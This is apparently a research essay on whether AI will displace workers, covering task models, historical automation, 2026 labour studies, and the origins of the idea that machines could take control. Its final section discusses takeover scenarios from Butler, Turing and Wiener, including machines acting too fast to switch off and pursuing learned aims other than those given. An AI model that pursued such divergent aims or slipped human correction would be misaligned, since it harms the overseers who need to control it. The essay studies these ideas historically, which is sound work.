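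This doesn't work if people buy little more of the product when it gets cheaper. After the war, American farm output per worker grew by 5.7 per cent a year but total farm output grew by only 1.4 per cent, which is why so many farm jobs disappeared. New jobs then have to come from other industries. As in Senior's corkscrew example, families that spend less on food can spend more on schools, medicine and restaurants. The businesses that profit from the machines also spend more. Between 1947 and 1965, output per hour in the American private economy rose by 81 per cent, but employment still rose by 22 per cent because total output grew even faster.

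Investment also creates jobs, since people have to build the new machines and factories. Leontief doubted that investment alone could create many. He estimated that creating one extra job took $10,000 of investment around 1960 and $20,000 by 1979. One of his researchers had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and ran with fewer than fifty men per shift. His figures are a good reason not to expect many jobs in the factories themselves, but they exclude any jobs that cheaper copper created elsewhere.

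New kinds of work are the hardest source of jobs to forecast. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth argue that pessimists tend to look at better ways of making existing goods and miss the invention of new ones. A forecaster in 1930 could count the jobs a machine would remove from a car plant, but not the jobs that software would later create. Pessimistic forecasts therefore look better supported than they are, and optimists have to rely on jobs that nobody can yet describe.

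### The task model

Acemoglu and another economist, Pascual Restrepo, combined these forces in a single task model. *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work* (Han, 2026) describes the model's displacement effect, which occurs when machines take over tasks from people, and its reinstatement effect, which occurs when new technology creates tasks that people do better than machines. Cheaper production also raises total income, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do.

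Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, and buyers always spend 1 per cent of their income on each. When people do a task, they receive that spending as wages. When machines do it, their owners receive it as profit. People do 80 of the tasks, so they receive 80 per cent of income as wages. Machines then take over ten of those 80 tasks.

| | Tasks done by people | Labour's share of income | Total income needed to pay $800 in wages |
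|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 80% | $1,000 |
| Machines take ten tasks | 70 | 70% | $1,143 |
| Machines take ten, and five new human tasks replace old machine tasks | 75 | 75% | $1,067 |

Without new tasks, income has to grow by a factor of 80/70, or about 14 per cent, to keep total wages level. If the number of workers is rising, it has to grow by more to maintain pay per worker. The direct saving from the machines may be much smaller. If they do the ten tasks for 20 per cent less than people did, they save a fifth of a tenth of all spending, or 2 per cent. The rest has to come from further investment or from improvements in the other ninety tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies", good enough to replace workers but not productive enough to make up for the lost wages.

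The growth needed to keep wages level also rises as people have fewer tasks left. If they do only 20 tasks and lose ten, income has to double, and if they lose the last one, no amount of growth would be enough.

All of this assumes that buyers spend a fixed share of their income on each task, so that when a task gets cheaper, they buy just enough more of it to keep their spending the same. If human tasks are hard to replace and buyers soon have all the machine-made goods they want, spending on the 30 machine tasks might instead fall from 30 per cent of income to 20. The 70 human tasks would then receive 80 per cent, and workers would have their old share back. A school that buys cheaper desks still needs as many teachers, and it may use the savings to pay them more. But this protects workers only as long as buyers need something that machines can't do.

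In the discussion below the LessWrong essay, its author sketches the opposite case. Some output comes from people using equipment and some from machines working alone, and buyers don't care which they get. Investors put their money wherever it earns more. If a third of the income from human production goes to equipment, wages avoid falling only if human production improves at least a third as fast as fully automatic production. If automatic production improves by 10 per cent a year and human production by 1 or 2, wages keep falling. This case went untested in the twentieth century because so few machines could work without people.

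### Leontief's horses

Leontief's best-known warning is a chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. He wrote that the role of human beings as the most important factor of production was bound to diminish, as the role of horses had when tractors arrived. Workers could delay this by accepting lower pay, just as a farmer could delay buying a tractor by cutting his horses' oats. But tractors would keep improving, and horses need a minimum amount of food.

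Leontief mainly disputed the belief that a displaced worker must be able to find another job somewhere. He saw no law of economics that guaranteed this for people, just as none had guaranteed it for horses. He was right, but it doesn't follow that mass unemployment was coming soon. When he and Duchin modelled the American economy in detail, they concluded that under certain conditions automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

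The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports that tractors outnumbered them on farms by the 1954 census, which counted about 4.69 million tractors and 4.1 million animals. In 1940, however, most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

Before the petrol engine, horses survived new machines much as workers did. The railway reduced the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. By 1900, there was a long record of mistaken predictions that machines would replace horses. The petrol engine finally did replace them because, after years of small improvements, it could do nearly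 everything that horses did, including the jobs that railways had created for them.

Mokyr and colleagues argued in their 2015 paper that comparative advantage should keep most workers useful even alongside very capable machines. The LessWrong essay shows why comparative advantage didn't keep horses in work. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or move five tons of goods a mile, and a tractor can plough five acres or move fifty tons a mile. Ploughing an acre means giving up five tons of transport for the horse and ten for the tractor, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. Each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to move ten more tons. But if hauling those ten tons earns less than the horse costs to keep for a day, the farmer does better without the horse. A person can likewise have a comparative advantage in something and still be unable to live on what it pays.

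People fared better than horses in the twentieth century because they could do many more kinds of work, not simply because new tasks appeared. A horse had little to offer except strength and speed. When engines took over heavy labour, people still had to run the machines, keep the accounts and look after the sick. Leontief thought growing demand for mental work had raised wages for two hundred years, and he expected computers to reverse the trend. So far, median real wages in the United States have not fallen as he feared, though they have grown slowly since 1979.

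People can also own the machines, as the farmers who replaced their horses did. In the example of the 100 tasks, someone who owns an equal share of all the machines gains whenever total income grows, even if wages fall. Someone with no savings depends entirely on wages, so their position is closer to the horse's.

People can also vote. "But human beings are not horses," Leontief wrote in 1979, "they can reason". He joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget. He proposed shorter working hours, with public payments to make up the lost income. He opposed making it up through higher hourly wages, since that would give employers a reason to automate faster. Voting can't create demand for labour, but it can give people a share of what machines produce. According to the argument about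 gradual disempowerment, it might no longer do so once governments didn't need workers.

### The 47 per cent

The most quoted estimate of the following generation came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who concluded in 2013 that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, and an algorithm extended those judgements to about 700. Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might become able to do, not how many jobs employers would cut or how many new ones would appear, though many readers took the figure as a forecast of unemployment.

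Han cites the main correction, made by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn for the OECD in 2016. They looked at the tasks that individual workers do instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. Two bookkeepers may do quite different work, and one who mostly advises clients is harder to replace. They estimated that 9 per cent of jobs across OECD countries were at high risk of automation. The gap between this figure and the earlier 47 per cent comes largely from the choice of method, which is a good reason to distrust precise figures from either method.

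In 2019, six years after the 47 per cent estimate, American unemployment was at its lowest since the 1960s, and by 2025 employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013. The estimate was wrong as a forecast of mass unemployment within a decade, though the longer of its two deadlines falls in 2033. It is harder to judge as an estimate of what machines can do, because employment figures don't record which tasks people have stopped doing within their jobs.

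## Is AI's effect on work following the earlier pattern?

By late 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, describes a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which employers take on few people but also dismiss few, and which Goldman Sachs expects to last another year. Such a market is hardest on people who don't have a job yet. These conditions would fit the earlier pattern, in which machines took over some tasks and people moved to others, but they would also fit the first years of a new pattern in which machines take over the new tasks as well.

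### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks. Software development is highly exposed and construction is not.

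Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025, and there was no comparable gap among older workers.

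The decline came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and base pay followed a similar trend in more and less exposed work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Youth employment fell in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, but not where they tend to work through tasks with it. The researchers suspect that AI replaces knowledge that can be learned from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and complements knowledge that comes from experience.

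They call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. The biggest complication is education, because exposed occupations employ more graduates. Adjusting for this shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. If AI hurts graduates because it can do what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the real effect. But much of the 18-point gap has nothing to do with AI if something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

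The post-pandemic correction and higher interest rates don't seem to explain all of the decline in occupations exposed to AI. These occupations boomed during the pandemic and then fell back, but by November 2022 they had already returned to roughly their old position relative to other work. They have since fallen about 17 points below that position, and the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

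The size of the gap is less certain. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. The researchers' own summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), traces most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to revised survey weights. The national gap is probably real but smaller than 19 per cent.

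### Why other studies find little

The best evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting, journalism and customer support. They compared chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use chatbots, before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero, and could rule out any larger than 2 per cent.

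Users' work had changed more than their pay. Most spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. These new tasks are a small-scale example of the task model's reinstatement effect.

In Denmark too, young people's employment fell in occupations exposed to AI. But Humlum and Vestergaard could identify which employers had adopted chatbots, and those employers had not cut back on young workers more than other employers had. If AI were replacing junior workers, one would expect the firms using it to hire fewer of them than other firms do.

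This is a serious objection to blaming AI, but it leaves some room for doubt. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work next year, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already uses AI. In both cases, employment would fall at firms that hadn't adopted AI themselves. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, when few AI systems could finish a job without help. More recent French evidence is similar, however. *Generative AI*, written for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in October 2026, reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, while total employment at firms using AI intensively was no different from that at other firms.

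Other studies find no effect because they look at larger groups. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of American occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before generative AI was widespread. It found no visible connection between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. A further analysis in October 2026 still found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

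These findings conflict with the ADP data less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so large job losses among them in more exposed occupations hardly affect the total. The unemployment rate also excludes people who settle for different work, such as a graduate who would once have become a programmer and now manages a shop. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses in this age group, and its total employment fell by only 2 per cent.

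AI has probably reduced junior hiring in exposed occupations, but nobody has established by how much. The largest estimate in the debate is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 rate. It comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Irwin and Brown describe in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report acknowledges that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of this. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) notes that the European Central Bank and the OECD likewise attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a mismatch of skills.

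### Losses that appear before new jobs

Even accurate figures might be misleading this early. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that statistics record the jobs a technology removes sooner than the jobs it creates. In their example, an established software company that uses an AI system to answer support requests needs fewer staff hours almost at once, because it already has customers and a queue of requests. An entrepreneur can use the same system to write a new product. The code may be ready within weeks, but the entrepreneur still has to find customers and show that the product is reliable before hiring anybody.

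The paper used American census data on the age of firms to see how this worked with computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost nearly a million a year. By 1998, firms founded in 1978 or later had 42 per cent of all employees. Employment at new firms was fairly durable, since each year's group still had about 80 per cent of its original employment five years later.

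That alone is weak evidence about the effect of computers, because new firms replace old ones in any economy. The more relevant test compares 84 industries that differed in their exposure to automation. By 1982, older firms in an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had lost jobs equal to about 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment, relative to the average industry. New firms had gained less than 1 per cent. By 1998 the estimates were a loss of about 9 per cent and a gain of 6. The early loss is statistically solid, but the margins of error on both 1998 figures are larger than the figures. The evidence that losses came first is therefore much stronger than the evidence that new jobs made up for them.

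Esposito and Zhang then simulated an AI improvement that makes computing 50 per cent more efficient and new projects easier to start. If the whole improvement arrives at once, hours of paid work fall by 4.6 per cent immediately and recover after about three years. If it spreads over seven years, which is closer to the observed pace of adoption, hours fall by at most 0.23 per cent, after nearly four years, and recover after about seven. That dip would be too small to see in employment statistics. American records up to early 2026 show no greater job losses in the industries most exposed to language models, beyond what chance could produce, and no more jobs at newly opened workplaces. Esposito and Zhang note that their model predicts this result, but that it would also appear if AI had no effect at all.

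Delays in recording new work could make the dip look worse than it is. New work often begins outside company payrolls, with founders working unpaid or hiring freelancers. If this work takes one to three years on average to enter the statistics, the 0.23 per cent dip would appear as 0.6 to 1 per cent, and the recovery could seem to take almost twelve years instead of seven.

So the presence or absence of early job losses doesn't show whether AI will reduce employment in the long run. The optimistic part of the paper is weaker. Its model assumes that AI improves once and then stops, which gives the economy time to adjust. It also assumes that every task AI performs still needs some human checking, and that every new product needs people to maintain it. New activity in the model therefore always creates work for people, which is what pessimists doubt. Both authors work for micro1, a company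 that supplies human experts to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work.

### What AI can do and what people produce with it

AI's abilities have changed much faster than employment has. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent at first, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

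A rise like this can leave employment unaffected for some time and then start to affect it quite suddenly. Suppose a project costs $600 when a person does it, the agent costs almost nothing, and checking its work costs $100. A client with 100 projects would pay people $60,000. With an agent that succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time, the client would pay $10,000 for checking and $58,500 for people to redo the failures, a total of $68,500, so using only people is cheaper. At 41.3 per cent the total is about $45,000, a saving of a quarter. The agent becomes worth using once it succeeds more than one time in six. Most of the employment data come from before agents were this good, and even the ADP records stop five months before the 41.3 per cent result.

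More capable tools also don't raise output evenly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads had not risen to match. Someone still has to decide what is worth building, test it and get it to users, who have limited time to try new programs. When coding speeds up, these other tasks become the bottleneck, and the people who do them should be in greater demand for as long as AI can't do these tasks too.

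### When machines can do nearly everything

New tasks help displaced workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines can, and some argue that AI could remove that advantage. When telephone exchanges or power looms removed jobs, people had other abilities that no machine came close to matching. According to *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026), earlier machines mostly substituted for physical effort and complemented thinking, whereas AI increasingly substitutes for thinking. If a system can learn almost any mental task, it may take over a new kind of office work as soon as somebody invents it. If robots could do the same for physical work, workers couldn't turn to that instead.

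The task model's example of 100 tasks shows how the problem grows as people lose them one at a time.

| Tasks people do before losing one | Growth in total income needed to keep wages level | Time needed at 3% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.3% | 5 months |
| 20 | 5.3% | 21 months |
| 5 | 25% | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 100% | 23 years |
| 1 | no amount is enough | never |

On this view, early automation is easy to absorb, so two centuries of successful adjustment are weak evidence of how people would adjust to losing the last few tasks. AI might also speed up growth. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year, income would double in about seven years instead of 23, but wages would still fall if people lost the next task sooner than that.

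Economists disagree about whether human work would ever become so scarce. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines steadily automate more complex ones. If there are always enough harder tasks that machines can't yet do, wages can rise forever, because people do the remaining work with ever more capital. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation moves faster than investment, because too many workers then compete for the remaining tasks.

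Bottlenecks are the most common reason to expect a milder effect. Suppose a building survey requires a $900 technical report and an hour of an inspector's time at $100. If AI cuts the cost of the report to $10, the inspector's share of the price rises from 10 per cent to 91 per cent, and cheaper surveys may bring more customers. But if a machine later does the inspection for $5, customers have no reason to pay a person more than that unless the law requires a human inspector or they insist on one themselves. Workers at a bottleneck can therefore be unusually well paid just before they become replaceable.

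In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, who helped to develop the task model, considers the extreme case in which computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottlenecks, the work that growth depends on, from supplementary work, which growth can continue without. As computing power expands in his model, computers take over every bottleneck. People may keep some of the supplementary work, because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

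Total wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. If total income grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent, total wages would rise by two-thirds. Comparative advantage can produce this result, but as with the horses and tractors, it doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. Pay in the remaining jobs depends on computing power staying scarce.

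Some work might be safe because many people may prefer a human nurse, priest or musician even if a machine is technically better. In the example of the 100 tasks, suppose that people keep five for this reason and lose the other 75 they now do. Labour's share settles at 5 per cent, and wages then rise with the economy. But total income would have to be sixteen times what it is today before total wages returned to their old level, which would take more than ninety years at 3 per cent growth. Demand for human company could keep paid work in existence without doing much for the people who lost the other jobs, unless buyers also spent a far larger part of their income on it.

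In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) is fairly confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment. He thinks gloomy forecasts pay too little attention to demand, and asks what all the extra output would be for if nobody had work. This is a good question for anyone who predicts both very rapid growth and mass unemployment. One possible answer is that the owners of machines would spend much of their income on more machines, as they already do with data centres. That spending employs builders and engineers today, but the argument for near-complete automation assumes it eventually won't.

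### What would distinguish the two patterns

The unemployment rate will be a poor guide to whether AI is following the earlier pattern. It could rise for a few years under that pattern while new industries grew, or stay low under a new one if people took worse-paid work. Some forecasts do depend on it, though. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, a forecast cited by Humlum and Vestergaard. By 2030 it will be clear whether he was right.

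A better sign would be whether new activity employs people. Esposito and Zhang propose dividing the paid hours in new activities by the hours that machines have displaced. A rough historical equivalent for 1990–2018 is 1.09, meaning that newly named jobs provided slightly more work than was lost in occupations that had fallen behind. They also cite studies finding that AI has raised the formation of new firms by 10 to 20 per cent in the industries it suits best. The old pattern is holding if those firms grow and hire as computer-era firms did, but the ratio should stay well below one if their sales grow and their staff numbers do not.

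How long people keep the new tasks also matters. Danish office workers now check and correct what chatbots write. Under the earlier pattern, some of this checking would grow into established occupations with rising pay. If AI takes over the checking within two or three years, then new tasks are still appearing but no longer protect workers for long.

Pay in less exposed occupations would show what happens to people who move into them. Young Americans have so far found other work. If demand for that work is strong, its pay should keep up with the rest of the economy. If displaced workers are crowding into it, real wages there should fall even while employment rises, as they did for handloom weavers before 1820. A falling labour share during fast growth would be a further sign that machines were doing more of the work that adds to income. A few years of falling wages in these occupations, or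 of a falling labour share, would not prove that the pattern is new, since something similar may have happened in early nineteenth-century Britain.

It could take a long time to see whether employment recovers. If the seven-year simulation starts at the release of ChatGPT, employment should be near its lowest point in late 2026 and recover in late 2029. But slow record-keeping could delay evidence of the recovery until as late as 2034, when AI would have had another eight years to improve.

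## Who first argued that machines could take control, and how did the argument reach AI research?

On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. In the letter, later reprinted in his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), Butler asked what would follow humanity as the dominant species, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that machines would one day be to people what people are to horses and dogs. He urged his readers to destroy every machine at once, and argued that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

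Others had complained before Butler that machines ruled their lives, but his version is the one Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener later cited. Butler returned to England in 1864 and expanded the letter into three chapters of *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about an imaginary country. The narrator discovers that the inhabitants keep old machines in museums and would think anyone who wanted to build new ones was mad. He translates the treatise that had persuaded their ancestors to destroy most of their machinery about five hundred years earlier. The civil war that followed reportedly halved the population.

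### The argument of "The Book of the Machines"

"The Book of the Machines" admits that existing machines are harmless, but warns of "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". It supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and points to how far machines have come in the last thousand. Anyone looking at the young earth, when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have wrongly said that nothing conscious could ever come from it. The treatise therefore argues that the absence of a mind in the steam engines of its time doesn't show that later machines will lack one.

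He then argues that people can no longer do without machines. If they lost every tool, and all knowledge of how to make one, they would be extinct in six weeks. Losing just steam power would be like doubling the population overnight without adding any food, because steam power has let the population grow. Giving up machines would therefore do more harm the longer people wait.

Butler next explains why people keep improving machines anyway. Animals improve because they struggle with one another and the weaker die. Machines can't struggle, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who uses inferior machines, or fails to replace old ones with better, falls behind his competitors and may be ruined. Better designs therefore replace worse ones, even though machines have no desires. William Mildmay had described the same pressure in 1765 as a reason for Britain to adopt machinery.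 Butler added the question of how this pressure changes machines over many generations.

The author expects machines to take control without a fight. The change will come "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and most people will accept any arrangement that gives them "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate". Their wishes will never clash with the machines' enough to start a war. He therefore wants his country to destroy the inventions of the last three hundred years while it still can.

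### His answers to objections

The treatise considers the objection that machines are only servants, since people scrap any machine that stops being useful. It answers that a servant can become a master by small steps. It cites the colliers, stokers, coal merchants and sailors who spend their lives supplying engines with fuel, and suggests that more people may already tend machines than tend other people. But a stoker takes his orders from the engine's owner, which makes the argument less convincing. Seymour Melman's objection that people may be captives, but "only of other men", applies here.

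Another objection is that machines can't reproduce. The author replies that red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system, and people could play the bee's role for machines. Steam engines don't make other steam engines, but other machines make each of their parts, so he compares an engine to a city whose members each have their own breeders. The argument shows that machines could multiply without being able to copy themselves. But people, unlike bees, could decide to stop helping, so he still needs competition to explain why they won't.

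The author compares the free will of an engine with that of its driver. The engine has to run when the steam is up, while the driver can stop it whenever he likes, but the author observes that drivers hardly ever stop a train on a whim. The driver stops where other people have told him to, and he obeys them because they give him food and warmth, much as coal and water keep the engine going. This is a good description of how little discretion a person may have inside a large organisation, though it is a poor argument that engines are alive.

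The objection that troubles him most is that domestication might be pleasant. Machines would need people to feed and repair them, so they would presumably treat people well, perhaps better than people now treat each other. He has no real answer to this. He writes, "With those who can argue in this way I have nothing in common," and says the thought of his descendants being surpassed fills him with horror. People who now count a comfortable loss of control to AI as a catastrophe have the same difficulty explaining what is bad about it to somebody who would be content.

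### Machines as limbs

One Erewhonian tried to refute the treatise. He argued that man is "a machinate mammal" and that machines are extra limbs, which people can detach and leave lying about. In his view, a spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. He feared that machines would make life so easy that the human body would waste away. He also said that the rich have far more limbs than the poor, because they can attach a special train to themselves whenever they want.

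On this view machines can't take control, because each machine is part of a person, and what matters is whom it belongs to. Butler had published this view himself in 1865, in a second piece for the same newspaper. There he said that his own first piece, which he attributed to "a previous correspondent of this paper," was mistaken to treat machines as creatures in their own right.

### Was he joking?

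Butler was certainly joking about some of it. The Erewhonians settle on destroying 271 years' worth of inventions instead of three hundred, after several years of wrangling over whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen. The narrator thinks they "cut their throats" by following a clever philosopher against common sense. Reviewers took the chapters as an attempt to make Darwin look absurd. Butler denied this in a preface later in 1872, saying he had the deepest admiration for Darwin. He hinted that his target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he didn't name.

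Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, nevertheless calls the chapters a satire of Darwin's theory. On this reading, Butler was pressing Darwin to say where the first living thing came from. If life arose from ordinary matter, then a complicated enough machine might count as alive too. This reading fits Butler's later books, which attacked Darwin openly, better than it fits his attitude in the 1860s. In 1865 he wrote to Darwin that he had always delighted in the *Origin*.

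If Butler meant the chapters as a display of bad analogies, he probably didn't believe that steam engines were evolving into our masters. Much of the case that machines could be alive rests on comparisons with clover, potatoes and oysters, which the satire undermines most. The claims about dependence and competition describe how people behave and don't rely on those comparisons, so the satire doesn't affect whether they are true.

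### Turing expects machines to take control

Turing, the English mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, read *Erewhon* when he was young. His mother thought it may have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine, and he listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In that paper he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection, and hoped it would be faster because the experimenter wouldn't have to wait for the unfit to die.

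Turing went further in a talk of about 1951 called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", which Gonçalves quotes at length. He predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. But once machines had begun to think, he expected them to overtake people quickly. The machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people would eventually have to "expect the machines to take control", in the way described in *Erewhon*.

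Turing adopted Butler's conclusion but gave different reasons for it. In *Erewhon*, people need machines and compete to improve them, which lets machines gain control even if they are not clever. Turing thought machines would gain control because they would be cleverer than people, but he did not explain why greater intelligence would lead to control, or why machines would seek it. In a BBC broadcast in May 1951, he said that even if people kept machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species would feel greatly humbled.

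Gonçalves argues that Turing, too, was being ironic with a serious purpose. He was mocking intellectuals who valued thinking partly because it gave them a commanding position, and he looked forward to machines that would take that position away. He imagined ordinary people owning and teaching these machines, and boasting about the funny things their machines had said that morning. This explains why he sounded so cheerful about being overtaken, but Gonçalves thinks he did believe that such machines were possible. Companies, rather than individual owners, have since built most of them.

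### Wiener's argument

Wiener defended Butler in a 1960 article in *Science*. He wrote that many people dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and so would always remain open to human correction. He thought a checkers-playing program had already refuted this assumption.

The program scored each legal move on factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and played the move with the highest score. From time to time it stopped to review past games and adjusted the weight of each factor according to what had distinguished wins from losses. After ten to twenty hours of practice, it could beat its programmer. He had chosen the factors, but the weights came from past games, and the program's tactics could surprise him.

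Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he argued that they might do so too late, because the machine acts much faster than they can follow. A driver who takes a minute to notice a wall will hit it, however good the brakes are. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the patient's muscles are sound but the brain no longer receives signals about their position, so he can't stand up. The power to switch off a machine is similarly useless to someone who doesn't know when to use it. This answers Turing's remark about turning off the power better than any suggestion that the machine would resist.

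The last part of the argument concerns the machine's purpose. A manufacturer who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may be bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He wanted profit but programmed the factory for output, and he didn't notice when making more bottles stopped being profitable. The factory does exactly what he specified, and it doesn't have to be hostile or even very intelligent to cause this loss.

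Wiener's other example is a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Programmers would have to train it on war games, because gathering enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the expense of everything the country cares about. *God and Golem, Inc.*, which Wiener finished in 1963, says that such a machine would pursue victory even if its own side were exterminated, unless its program defined victory to include survival.

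The war game is a stronger example than the bottle factory. Most factory owners would notice the bottles piling up in the yard, and if one went bankrupt, the others would learn to include sales in the program. People correct most badly stated aims by trying them and seeing what goes wrong. Wiener limited his warning to machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for that. The argument is therefore weak where mistakes are visible and do little harm, and how much it should worry anyone about AI depends on how many important decisions could lead to mistakes that are hard to see or do serious harm.

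Wiener was less clear about whether literal obedience was the whole problem. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he had said that a decision-making machine that can't learn will be literal-minded, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a couple's wish for money as compensation for their son's death. One that can learn is more like a genie let out of a bottle, and need not decide as its owner would. By 1963 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded as well. Careful wording might prevent the harm done by a machine that follows instructions literally, but not the harm done by one that has learned to pursue something other than what it was told.

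### Slaves in both senses

Wiener warned about machines' effect on work before he warned that they could take control, and both warnings concerned the same change in machines. The first industrial revolution had replaced muscle, and he expected the second to replace judgement, at least the routine kind, in offices as well as factories, though not in the corner grocery or the local garage.

Shortly before Wiener wrote to the union leader Walter Reuther in August 1949, a large corporation asked him whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. His technical advice would have been to build a small, cheap computer and connect it to measuring instruments and moving parts, but he refused to give it. He told Reuther that his refusal would achieve little because somebody else would soon suggest the same thing. He offered to help the unions either make the machines themselves and keep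 the profits for labour, or suppress the idea completely. He wanted no part in "selling labor down the river". Butler's claim that people do the machines' struggling for them describes Wiener's position quite well, since he disliked where the technology was going but couldn't stop it by declining to work on it.

Wiener thought an automatic machine was "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor", and that anyone competing with it would therefore have to accept a slave's terms. This is true only of people who have nothing to sell except the labor that competes with the machine. In 1963 he declared that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural", but American unemployment was about to fall to its lowest level in years.

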